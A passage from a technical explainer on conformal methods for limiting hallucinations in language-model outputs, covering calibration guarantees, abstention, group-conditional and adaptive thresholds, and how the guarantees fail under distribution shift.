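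With nine calibration responses and an 80% target, the cut-off is the eighth-smallest threshold. Suppose the responses are independent draws and no two thresholds are equal. The cut-off's true success rate is then below x exactly when at least eight of the nine calibration thresholds fall in the lowest share x of all possible thresholds. This has probability

P(success rate < x) = 9x⁸(1 − x) + x⁹.

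This distribution is Beta(8, 2). Its mean is the guaranteed 80%, but for one calibration set in twenty, the true success rate is below about 57%.

The same formula gives the exact bound for a fixed rule that leaves eight of nine responses clean, which is also 57%. The conformal cut-off leaves eight of the nine calibration responses clean, so the same bound applies. The developer chose the cut-off after seeing the labels, but this doesn't invalidate the bound because they had decided in advance to use the eighth-smallest threshold, whatever its value.

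The success rate varies less from one calibration set to another when the sets are larger. At the same 80% target, one calibration set in twenty gives a success rate below about 73% with 99 responses, and below about 78% with 999. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 responses at a time and found that the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits. Some of that variation must come from the test sets, which also had only 25 responses each.

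A developer who wants a guarantee for the particular calibration set they drew can choose a stricter threshold, but this requires more labeled responses. Even using the largest threshold among n calibration responses guarantees an 80% success rate with 95% confidence only if 0.8ⁿ is at most 0.05, so n must be at least 14. Guaranteeing 80% on average over calibration sets requires only four responses. For a 95% success rate, the minimum is 59 responses for the guarantee with 95% confidence and 19 for the average guarantee.

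### Declining to answer with a bound

Few studies compare a calibrated threshold with an uncalibrated one on the same scores. Most vary the score or compare ways of calibrating it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) includes one direct comparison, for the decision to release or withhold a whole answer.

The system generates one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 0.9. The score is the number of extra answers that the model itself judges to match the original. A variant, the expected match count, asks the model once how many match and averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability it gives each. The system answers if the score is at least the threshold λ, and otherwise abstains.

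The uncalibrated baseline uses the lowest λ that keeps the share of wrong answers in the labelled data at or below the target α. The conformal version replaces α with the smaller limit used in conformal filtering, α − (1 − α)/n, where n is the number of labelled questions. With 100 labelled questions and a 5% target, the conformal version allows four errors in the labelled data and the baseline allows five. With fewer than 19 labelled questions, the conformal version doesn't answer any questions.

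Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested both versions with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. The table shows results for the expected match count at a 5% target, averaged over ten random calibration sets of each size.

| Labelled questions | Wrong, baseline | Refused, baseline | Wrong, conformal | Refused, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
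| 10 | 7.9% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 23% | 5.4% | 36% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 28% | 2.3% | 61% |
| 60 | 5.9% | 25% | 3.4% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 34% | 3.5% | 38% |
| 3,200 | 3.6% | 32% | 3.5% | 33% |

With 60 questions or fewer, the baseline exceeded the target, while the conformal version mostly stayed within it by refusing more questions. Its 5.4% with 20 questions is within the variation between draws. With 100 or more, the two versions performed almost the same, so the correction matters most when labels are scarce. However, this baseline uses labels to set its threshold, so the experiment does not test a threshold that a developer picks without labels.

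The choice of score had a larger effect than the correction. The next table compares three scores under the conformal rule, using the largest calibration sets.

| Score | Temporal Sequences, 5% target: refused | Wrong | TriviaQA, 10% target: refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected match count | 33% | 3.5% | 65% | 7.1% |
| Match count | 41% | 1.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 61% | 3.8% | 54% | 6.2% |

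Log-probability did much worse on Temporal Sequences, where many answers are long, and best on TriviaQA, where they are short. At a 20% target on TriviaQA, it did slightly worse than the match scores. Using the plain match count at the 10% target meant refusing every TriviaQA question. This count cannot exceed ten, so the likely reason is that over 10% of questions had a wrong answer that all ten extra answers seemed to match.

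The guarantee is also weaker than a user might expect, because it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses to answer. On TriviaQA, the system using the expected match count answered 7.1% of questions wrongly, within the 10% target. But it answered only 35% in total, so about one in five of its answers was wrong.

The labels add further uncertainty. On Temporal Sequences, they came from Gemini Pro, which compared each answer with the reference. After manually checking 100 answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, a difference as large as the target error rate.

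They also tested methods that aim for a guarantee on each calibration set with 95% confidence, but some of the published results do not fit the formulas. One method uses a bound based on relative entropy. With ten labelled questions and no errors, its formula allows a true error rate of up to 34%. At a 10% target, the method should therefore refuse every question, yet the results table reports that, with the expected match count, it refused 0.4% of them. These figures can't show how many more questions a method must refuse to give a stronger guarantee.

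### Offering several answers

Instead of releasing one answer or none, a system can offer a set of answers that probably includes a good one. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), the system builds the set one sample at a time:

1. The model generates a new answer.
2. The system discards it if its estimated quality is below one threshold, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above another.
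3. Otherwise, the system adds it to the set.
4. The system stops when its confidence in the whole set reaches a third threshold, or when it has used up its allowance of samples.

For example, the model might generate two reports on an X-ray that mention problems the image does not show, followed by an acceptable one. The set satisfies the promise once it contains the third report, even if the two false ones remain. A patient probably could not pick out the acceptable one, though a radiologist might.

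The guarantee has two levels, unlike that of ordinary conformal filtering. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the chosen thresholds must produce a set containing an acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new prompts. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at most one calibration set in twenty should lead to a success rate below 80%.

Quach and colleagues choose three thresholds at once with a general procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above ε, and it keeps the combination only if the hypothesis is rejected on the calibration data. A correction for the number of tests limits the chance of accepting any bad combination to δ. The developer can then choose any accepted combination, for example the one that gives the smallest sets.

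Quach and colleagues report that the method met many target levels with a limited number of samples on question answering, summarisation and radiology reports. But if the model rarely produces an acceptable answer within the sample limit, every combination may fail the test. The method can also mark individual sentences or phrases as probably correct, which is closer to filtering and helps the reader somewhat in using the set.

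### Limiting false alarms

A detector can also have a guaranteed limit on its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combine several uncertainty scores and limit this rate. They calibrate only on prompts that the model usually answers correctly.

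For each score, the method computes a conformal p-value. If a new prompt has an uncertainty score t and the calibration set has n prompts with scores s₁ to s_n, then

p = (1 + number of s_i that are at least t) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few correctly answered prompts had uncertainty this high. The reasoning is the same as in conformal filtering, since a new correctly answered prompt is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones.

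Testing four scores separately would create four chances of a false alarm on a correct answer. The method therefore sorts the p-values and compares each with a different limit. For a 10% false-alarm rate, and leaving out a small safety margin, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. If the p-values are 0.015, 0.020, 0.30 and 0.60, the smallest is above its limit of 0.012, but the second is below its limit of 0.024, so the method flags the prompt, though neither of these two fairly unusual scores would have raised an alarm alone.

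Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested four open models on CoQA and TriviaQA. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combined method caught 57% to 71% of the hallucination-prone prompts on CoQA and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. For every model on CoQA, at least one single score did better. The combined method was more consistent, because the best single score changed from model to model, and the detection rate of one score that measures shared wording fell to 30% on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B.

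These experiments do not test the guarantee itself. The researchers adjusted the limits empirically to reach the 10% rate, and they acknowledge that 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for the strong theoretical guarantee. They also labelled the answers by word overlap, using the same ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, which can reject correct answers written as full sentences.

Even if it holds, a limit on false alarms does not limit how many hallucinations get through. A developer could limit those by calibrating on wrong answers instead. Suppose a system releases a new answer only if its confidence is higher than that of all 19 wrong answers in a calibration set. By the ranking argument, a new wrong answer has at most a one-in-twenty chance of release. But a large share of the released answers could still be wrong. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, about 25 wrong answers may pass.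 If only 30 right answers also pass, nearly half of the released answers are wrong.

### Limiting the share of false claims

Partial factuality limits how often the share of false claims in a response exceeds a chosen level. A filter can instead bound the average share of kept claims that are false. This is harder than bounding the chance that any false claim remains, because deleting a true claim can raise the share of remaining claims that are false, as it did in the five-claim biography.

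Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, use Learn-Then-Test to set such a bound for models that describe images. For each threshold λ, they compute the average false share R̂(λ) over n calibration responses, counting an emptied response as 0. They then add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value:

upper bound = R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

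With 400 responses and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 5.4 percentage points, so the measured false share must be at most about 4.6% to meet a 10% target.

That margin is enough for one threshold fixed in advance, but the method searches through up to 20,000. Allowing for all of them raises the margin to 0.124 and the guaranteed limit from 10% to 17.0%. Then 400 responses could not guarantee a 10% limit even if the filter deleted everything, because the margin alone is larger than 10%. The proof also needs a list of thresholds that does not depend on the calibration data, but Atabuzzaman and colleagues take theirs from the calibration scores.

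The comparison covers four scores, tested on descriptions of everyday scenes that the model LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 100 test images. One score is the probability that the model answers "yes" relative to "no" when asked whether a claim is true. Another comes from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well text matches an image. The last column of the table is the average share of false claims divided by the proportion of responses that kept any text.

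| Score | AUROC | False share, all responses | Responses emptied | False share where text remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.82 | 5.4% | 25% | 7% |
| Match according to CLIP | 0.63 | 10.2% | 57% | 24% |
| Token probability | 0.61 | 4.5% | 74% | 17% |
| Stability across network layers | 0.56 | 3.0% | 64% | 8% |

All four scores kept errors within the guaranteed 17% limit, but the better ranking left far fewer responses empty. The CLIP filter met the limit partly because empty responses count as error-free. In the responses that still had text, about a quarter of the claims were false on average.

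A score with a higher AUROC can preserve less text. When LLaVA-1.5 described specific types of birds, cars and dogs, filtering with the "yes" score (AUROC 0.77) left 78% of the responses empty, while filtering with the CLIP score (AUROC 0.66) left 61% empty. How much text a strict filter keeps depends mostly on whether false claims get some of the highest scores, and AUROC gives that part of the ranking no special weight.

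*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the correction for thousands of thresholds by accepting a weaker guarantee. Its method starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step while the average false share, with a small allowance for the new response, stays below the target. It stops before the first threshold that fails, even if a lower one would pass.

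The result bounds the false share, averaged over calibration sets, at α + Kε. K is the fastest rate at which the false share can change with the threshold, and ε measures how much the chosen threshold moves when one response in the data changes. The extra term Kε is small if the threshold is stable. But the false share of a single response jumps whenever the filter deletes a claim, so a finite K is hard to justify without smoothing.

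Prinster and colleagues' method kept the measured share of false claims at or below every target on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. It retained at least as many true claims as Learn-Then-Test, and often many more. Part of this advantage comes from its weaker guarantee. Learn-Then-Test limits the risk that an unlucky calibration set pushes the expected share of false claims above the target, while Prinster and colleagues guarantee only that the share meets the target on average over prompts and calibration sets.

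## Does an average guarantee protect every topic?

A conformal filter can meet a 90% target on average and still fail often on some topics. Suppose 80% of prompts are about famous people and 20% are about obscure ones. If the filtered response is free of false claims 98% of the time for famous people and 58% of the time for obscure ones, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90.

Out of 1,000 responses, 100 contain a false claim, and 84 of those are among the 200 responses about obscure people. The filter has met its target of keeping 90% of responses free of false claims, but a user who asks only about obscure people gets an error in 42% of responses. The basic conformal method permits this because its guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over prompts. A conditional guarantee would require 90% of responses within each named group to be free of false claims.

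### Why no filter can protect every prompt

The ideal guarantee would hold for every possible prompt x:

P(no false claim remains | prompt = x) ≥ 1 − α.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) cites earlier proofs that, without strong assumptions about the data, a method can achieve this only if its outputs are too cautious to be useful, which for a filter means empty responses.

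The calibration set will rarely contain the exact prompt a user types. Suppose someone asks about a sculptor who appears in none of the labelled responses. The model could be wrong about everything in this sculptor's life, including the claims with the highest scores. The calibration data does not rule this out, and neither does exchangeability, because one rare prompt hardly affects the average. A filter that had to be right 90% of the time about this sculptor, whatever the truth, would have to delete everything most of the time, and so would a filter held to that standard on any other prompt it had not seen. A developer could assume that similar prompts have similar error rates, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

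Practical methods therefore aim for a guarantee within groups that the developer names in advance.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest approach is to run the conformal procedure separately for each group. For example, a developer might label nine biographies of famous people and nine of obscure people, and set an 80% target.

| Subjects | Lowest safe thresholds | Shared cut-off | Group's own cut-off |
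|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Obscure | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 |

The shared cut-off is the 16th-smallest of all 18 thresholds. It is safe for all nine famous people but only seven of the nine obscure ones. With separate cut-offs, the filter would keep claims A, B, D and E in the five-claim biography from earlier if its subject were famous, and only A if the subject were obscure.

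The ranking argument behind conformal filtering also applies within a single group, so the guarantee holds for each group if the developer calibrates the filter separately on labelled responses from that group. A 90% target requires at least nine such responses per group. If a group makes up 1% of prompts, a developer who samples at random would need to label about 900 responses to expect nine from that group.

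Separate thresholds don't necessarily reduce the total number of errors. If both groups in the 1,000-response example had a success rate of exactly 90%, failures would fall from 84 to 20 for obscure people and rise from 16 to 80 for famous ones, leaving the total at 100. Readers interested in famous people would get more text and more errors. A developer could avoid this by keeping the stricter threshold for famous people, but this would delete more text overall.

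Groups can also overlap, since one person can be a woman, a politician and little known. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found that filters that met their target over a whole set of biographies missed it within demographic subgroups. One of their remedies starts with a single threshold. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the largest squared gap between its success rate and the target, weighted by group size, and recomputes the threshold for that group's members.

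Liu and Wu report that using information about subgroups consistently improved results within them without sacrificing the overall guarantee. However, they found the stopping rule in the proofs too conservative and replaced it with early stopping based on the calibration data. The improvements are therefore partly an experimental finding.

### A threshold that depends on the prompt

Cherian and colleagues replace the single cut-off with a function g(x) of the prompt's and response's features, such as their length or the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. If r is a response's lowest safe threshold, the regression minimises the pinball loss:

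- (1 − α)(r − g(x)) if the cut-off is too low;
- α(g(x) − r) if the cut-off is high enough.

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for a cut-off one unit too low and 0.1 for a cut-off one unit too high. If g had to be the same number for every response, the best choice would be a cut-off high enough for about 90% of them. If g can vary with page views, the cut-off can be higher for obscure people and lower for famous ones.

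Fitting this function to the calibration data alone would tend to set the cut-off slightly too low, for the same reason that ordinary conformal filtering needs a "+ 1". The method therefore includes the new response in the regression, even though that response's lowest safe threshold is unknown. It tries different values S for the threshold, refitting the function each time and checking whether the new cut-off is at least S. The highest S that passes becomes the cut-off.

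For every function f that the regression is allowed to use, the result satisfies

E[f(x) × (1{no false claim remains} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. (The exact equality requires a small amount of randomness in the cut-off.) If f is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the success rate within that group is exactly 1 − α, even if the groups overlap. If f is the number of page views, the guarantee covers an average weighted by page views, but not each level of popularity separately. If the only permitted function is a constant, the method reduces to an ordinary marginal guarantee.

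A group guarantee is still an average within the group. A filter could reach 90% on obscure people by doing well on athletes and badly on local politicians. Adding a feature for politicians would fix that, but only if the developer thought of it and had enough labels.

### Results on biographies

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the biographies and GPT-4o split them into claims. A language model labelled the claims using relevant Wikipedia passages, because human labelling on this scale would have been expensive.

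The ordinary conformal method's success rate varied with page views, and its responses were less reliable for people who probably appear less often in the training data. The conditional method stayed close to its target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about widely viewed people and fewer about obscure ones. The result is less certain for people with fewer than 100 monthly views, who made up only 1.5% of the data, or about 38 biographies in each test set of 2,500.

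In the main biography results, a response counts as a success if it contains no more than three false claims. Cherian and colleagues relaxed the standard because their claim scores were too weakly related to whether the claims were true. When they required zero false claims and also tried to keep most of the text, the probability they could guarantee was rarely above 50%. They suggest that tolerating some errors may suit requests such as ten ideas for a holiday. Tolerating errors is less suitable for a biography, particularly a short one.

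### Learning a better mixture of scores

The conditional method makes the guarantee fairer but does not improve the ranking of claims. Cherian and colleagues therefore also learn a new score from four existing ones:

score(c) = θ₁ × frequency + θ₂ × stated confidence + θ₃ × position + θ₄ × P(True).

They choose the weights that let the most claims survive, in a procedure they call conditional boosting:

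1. They divide part of the data into two halves.
2. They compute the conditional cut-off on the first half and count how many claims survive on the second.
3. They adjust the weights slightly to increase that number, and repeat with a new random split.
4. When the weights are final, they calibrate the filter on data that played no part in choosing them.

Changing the weights also changes the cut-off, so the third step must account for both effects. Cherian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the cut-off changes smoothly enough to calculate the right adjustment. The number of surviving claims changes in jumps, so they replace it with a smooth approximation.

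They tested the mixture on MedLFQA, a collection of several thousand medical questions. At a 90% target with no false claims allowed, the learned score kept 39% of claims on average, a substantial gain over the 24% kept by frequency scoring, but the filter still deleted about three in five claims.

The medical labels are also imperfect. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and then judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 201 of the questions, but language models wrote many of the others. A true claim that the reference answer leaves out would probably count as an error.

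### Lowering the target to keep more text

Cherian and colleagues' other approach fixes how much text should survive and lets the guarantee vary. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, but lowering the target to 63% preserved almost all of it. The system can show the user the lower percentage alongside the answer.

To choose the level, they first found the smallest α that kept at least 70% of the claims in each response. They then trained a quantile regression to predict this α from the features of a new prompt and response. To favor keeping text, they aimed for 70% retention on about 85% of prompts. Finally, they calibrated the filter on separate data, using each response's own α in the pinball loss.

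The issued probabilities should then be calibrated for whole responses, so that between 70% and 75% of the responses labelled 70% to 75% contain no false claims. This works only if the regression includes the issued level among its features. If the only feature is a constant, the theorem guarantees only that the average issued probability matches the average success rate, so a response labelled 90% might be no more likely to be free of false claims than one labelled 60%. In a simulation with this flaw, the issued probabilities were unrelated to the true ones.

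On the medical questions, the adaptive filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most responses. The issued probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and roughly matched the measured success rates. The lower end is partly a design choice, because Cherian and colleagues did not let α exceed 0.5. Some responses might have needed an even weaker guarantee to keep 70% of their claims.

### Adaptive filters in 2026

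Choosing groups and features by hand is laborious. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) instead use the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a small neural network on one part of the labelled data to predict a suitable cut-off, τ(x), for each prompt. They then divide each claim's uncertainty score by τ(x) and use a second part of the data to find a single conformal cut-off for the rescaled scores. Dividing by τ(x) makes this cut-off stricter for some prompts and looser for others.

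The test used 300 responses in each of eight categories, such as inventions, landmarks and artworks, with claim-conditioned probability as the score. The table shows success rates at an 80% target. "Average gap" is the average distance between a category's success rate and 80%, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral 7B, range across categories | Average gap | Gemma 3 12B, range across categories | Average gap |
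|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 73% to 86% | 3.60 | 65% to 88% | 6.45 |
| Adaptive, no category labels | 79% to 82% | 0.87 | 78% to 81% | 0.85 |
| Conditional boosting, with categories | 80% to 82% | 1.63 | 81% to 83% | 2.12 |
| Separate cut-off per category | 80% to 81% | 0.33 | 79% to 81% | 0.50 |

The adaptive method came close to matching the results of separate cut-offs without using the categories. Conditional boosting had larger gaps than the adaptive method because it was slightly too cautious, which is less worrying than letting through too many errors.

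The proof covers only the overall 80% success rate. The more even results across categories were observed in experiments, and might not extend to prompts unlike those in the training data. The figures are also averages over 100 random splits. In a single split, the adaptive method's success rate in a category typically differed from its average by five or six percentage points, compared with three or four for the single cut-off. Some of this variation arose because each category had only about 90 test responses.

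At the 80% target, the adaptive filter removed between 80% and 92% of claims in every category on Mistral, and about 82% of the correct claims overall. The single cut-off removed almost the same share. Adaptation therefore shifted deletions from categories that needed less filtering, such as inventions, to those that needed more, such as landmarks. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers checked only 40 of them against human judgments.

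Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, focus on keeping more text. Their system takes a weighted average of three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities one by one. For example, four claims with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give running products of 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps the first three. The running product estimates the chance that all the kept claims are true, if their errors are independent. Conformal calibration sets a separate threshold for each group, so the guarantee holds even if the errors are not independent or the estimates are poor.

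The next table compares three methods at a 90% target. Each cell gives the success rate followed by retention.

| Dataset | One threshold, as in Mohri and Hashimoto | Feature-based threshold, as in Cherian and colleagues | Three models and running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 90%, 2% | 90%, 31% | 90%, 50% |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 90%, 1% | 89%, 11% | 90%, 25% |
| ExpertQA | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 90%, 15% |

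The gains on medical questions and biographies are large, but the 2% baseline may be unusually weak, since Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of claims at the same target on MedLFQA with frequency scoring. The methods compared also differ in their scores, how they combine them and their thresholds, so the table cannot show how much each difference contributes to the gains.

Noh and colleagues also measured success within six medical groups at an 80% target. Their method reached 79% or 80% in every group, while the single threshold ranged from 73% to 84% and the feature-based threshold from 76% to 85%. Noh and colleagues argue that the groups, such as questions asking for an interpretation, were too complex for a linear function of simple features. But Cherian and colleagues' feature-based method can also use group membership as a feature. When Rubashevskii and colleagues gave it the categories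 directly, no category fell below the target. The feature-based method's uneven results therefore reflect the features it received more than a limit of the theory.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same kind of quantile regression to systems that offer several candidate answers, using it to decide which sampled answers to include. Harder questions get a looser threshold because they need a larger set to contain a correct answer. In a simulation with a 90% target, a single threshold fell short of the target on hard questions and exceeded it on easy ones. A learned threshold without the conformal correction narrowed the gap, and the corrected version came closest to the target across all ten levels of difficulty. The paper also offers a stricter version, which tightens the target in case the calibration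 set is unrepresentative by chance.

### Is a 63% guarantee better than almost no text?

Noh and colleagues object to adaptive levels in fields such as medicine and law, where they think the permitted error rate should be low and fixed. To illustrate the problem, they set the adaptive filter of Cherian and colleagues to keep about as much text as their own method did at a 90% target. On WikiBio, the adaptive filter kept 26% of claims, and 72% of its responses were free of errors. Noh and colleagues' method kept 28% of claims, and 90% of its responses were free of errors.

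This comparison is good evidence for using better claim scores, but weaker evidence against using adaptive levels. The adaptive filter did not violate a 90% guarantee, because the probabilities it guaranteed were lower. A filter could also combine adaptive levels with the scores from three models, which might raise the guaranteed probability above 72% for the same amount of text.

Whether a lower guarantee is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a response has ten claims, of which a 90% guarantee keeps one and a 63% guarantee keeps nine. If each kept claim is worth 1 point and a response with an error costs c points, the two versions are worth

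1 − 0.10c and 9 − 0.37c.

The longer version is better unless c is greater than 8/0.27, or about 30. An error in an album's release date is unlikely to be that serious, but an error in a drug dose could be.

The 63% also applies to the whole response. If nine claims were equally reliable and their errors independent, each would be about 95% likely to be true. That could be enough for a reader who plans to check the important claims anyway. But the guarantee does not identify the doubtful claim, so a reader who cannot check anything has to treat the whole answer with suspicion. Showing each claim's score might help, although the scores have no guarantee of their own.

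A high target can also look safer than it is, because an empty response counts as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports how often non-empty responses were fully supported. The test used Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Target | Responses with any text | Claims kept | Fully supported, among responses with text |
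|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 77% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 85% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 89% |

Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of responses with an unsupported claim, among those users would see, from 23% to 11%, but users would see only a quarter as many responses. For a user who needs an answer, the 80% filter is probably the better choice here, as long as the system displays the 77% success rate for visible responses instead of the 80% target.

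## How much useful text survives, and what breaks the guarantee?

An empty response counts as a success because it contains no false claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* examines how much this flatters conformal filtering. It uses the term empirical factuality (EF) for the usual measure, the share of responses with no false claims, and adds two others. The non-empty rate (NR) is the share of responses that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous empirical factuality (NvEF) is the share of these non-empty responses that have no false claims. By definition,

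EF = (1 − NR) + NR × NvEF.

Suppose a filter removes all the text from half of all responses, and 90% of the others contain no errors. Empty responses count as error-free, so EF is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95%. The filter meets a 95% target, but 10% of the responses that still have text contain an error.

A response can also keep some text and still be useless, like the earlier biography that said only that its subject was an American architect. The study therefore has a language model judge whether each response contains enough correct information to answer the prompt, and calls the share that do sufficient correctness. Conditional sufficient correctness counts only prompts whose unfiltered response was sufficient, so it excludes failures that filtering didn't cause. If 80 of 100 responses are sufficient before filtering and 40 afterwards, sufficient correctness is 40% and the conditional version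 is 50%.

### What a strict target costs

The study covered biographies of 601 people, about 1,000 MATH problems and 1,000 Natural Questions. Each prompt came with a source text: the person's Wikipedia page, background knowledge that OpenAI's GPT-5 nano wrote for the problem, or a passage containing the answer. This setup assumes that retrieval never fails, so a real system would probably do worse. The study tested 13 open models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, and used GPT-5 nano to split, label and merge the claims.

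Two graduate students labeled 200 biography claims to check GPT-5 nano's labels. GPT-5 nano agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. GPT-5 nano was therefore about as reliable as a student, but a 95% guarantee means less when people disagree on about a quarter of the claims.

Supplying the source considerably improved the unfiltered responses. On little-known people, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the Wikipedia page. Filtering was less successful because, at high factuality targets, it kept only a limited share of the true claims with every scoring method.

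Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, tested filters at very strict targets on 202 MATH problems that GPT-5 mini had solved in an average of 7.3 steps. Before filtering, 81% of the solutions were entirely correct. At a 97% target, a filter that scored steps mainly by resampling kept only 0.73 steps per solution, about a tenth of the original number, partly because it also deletes any step that relies on a deleted one. At 98% and 99%, even a filter with a trained score deleted everything. The researchers attribute this to having too few calibration examples with errors.

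A single cut-off high enough to remove the few false steps with very high scores also deletes most of the steps in the four out of five solutions that needed no filtering. A hand-set threshold at the same level would delete just as much, but the developer would not have to set it that high to meet a target.

### Small checkers as scorers

Better scores reduce these losses but don't require larger models. The study compared two ways of scoring claims within the same conformal filter. In one, a language model rates its confidence in each claim. In the other, an entailment model compares the claim with the source.

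On biographies, a small entailment model that read the whole source matched or beat the ratings of much larger language models. On MATH, filtering with the larger models' ratings kept more true claims and left fewer responses empty, with similar error rates. This is probably because a step in a calculation often follows from the problem without appearing in the source. The study's conclusion that small checkers consistently do better is therefore too strong.

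Its abstract also says entailment models need over 100 times less computation. Its table gives 1.44 × 10¹³ operations for a single call to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 4.9 × 10¹¹ for a single call to the entailment model, a ratio of about 29. In several experiments the researchers averaged five ratings per claim, which would raise the ratio to about 147 and may explain the abstract's figure.

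Using a larger language model did not reliably help. Larger Llama models kept more true claims, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, preserved as many sufficient answers at a 95% target as the 32-billion-parameter version. Some prompting changes helped more, including asking for numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, averaging several ratings, and providing the source. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or highlighted evidence did not reliably improve the scores.

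### When the errors change after calibration

A cut-off can fail if the system's errors start to score higher than those in the calibration set. The nine labelled biographies in the earlier example had lowest safe thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, which gave a cut-off of 4 for an 80% target. Suppose the developer switches to a model that repeats its mistakes more often, so that each false claim gets two more votes, up to the maximum of five. The thresholds become

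0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6.

The old cut-off now removes every error from five, rather than eight, of the nine biographies. Recalibrating on the new biographies gives a cut-off of six votes, but no claim can get more than five, so the filter deletes everything.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* reports two stress tests with similar results. In one, the researchers calibrated the filter on the 50 GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto labelled for each dataset, then applied it to responses from Qwen3-4B and two smaller models. For comparison, they also calibrated it on the tested model's own responses to 50 prompts.

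With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free responses could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the shortfall was largest on MATH. Some entailment scores still met the target on Qwen3-4B's responses, but only by deleting far more true claims, and they were less dependable with the other two models. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because people labelled the GPT-4 examples, while GPT-5 nano labelled the rest.

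In the other test, GPT-5 nano rewrote true claims as plausible false ones, like "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The researchers kept a false claim only if the model rated it as a mistake it might have made. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses and left the calibration set unchanged. The share of error-free responses dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew, and on MATH it fell rapidly even at the 10% rate.

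A small proportion of such claims can do this much damage because a single surviving error makes the whole response fail. In a response with 20 true claims, replacing 10% adds two false ones. If the filter has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it catches both 64% of the time. Replacing half adds ten false claims, and the chance of catching them all falls to 11%. The test is harsh because the researchers selected the false claims for their plausibility. It shows how the filter can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

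The researchers then added false claims to the calibration set too, while keeping the rate in the test responses at 25%. At a calibration rate of 10%, the filter still fell well short of its target. At 25%, it met the target again, but many more responses were empty, especially on MATH. The scores could not separate the planted claims from true ones, so the filter could remove the planted claims only by deleting most of the text.

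Neither test included a hand-set threshold, but one set at the same level would let through the same errors. A hand-set threshold comes with no guarantee, so a conformal filter may do more harm here if users keep relying on a 90% guarantee that no longer holds.

### Adjusting the cut-off to new data

If only the mix of prompts has changed, a developer can sometimes restore the guarantee without new labels. Emmenegger and colleagues point to work by Tibshirani and colleagues, who give each calibration example a weight:

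w(x) = (probability of x among new prompts) / (probability of x among calibration prompts).

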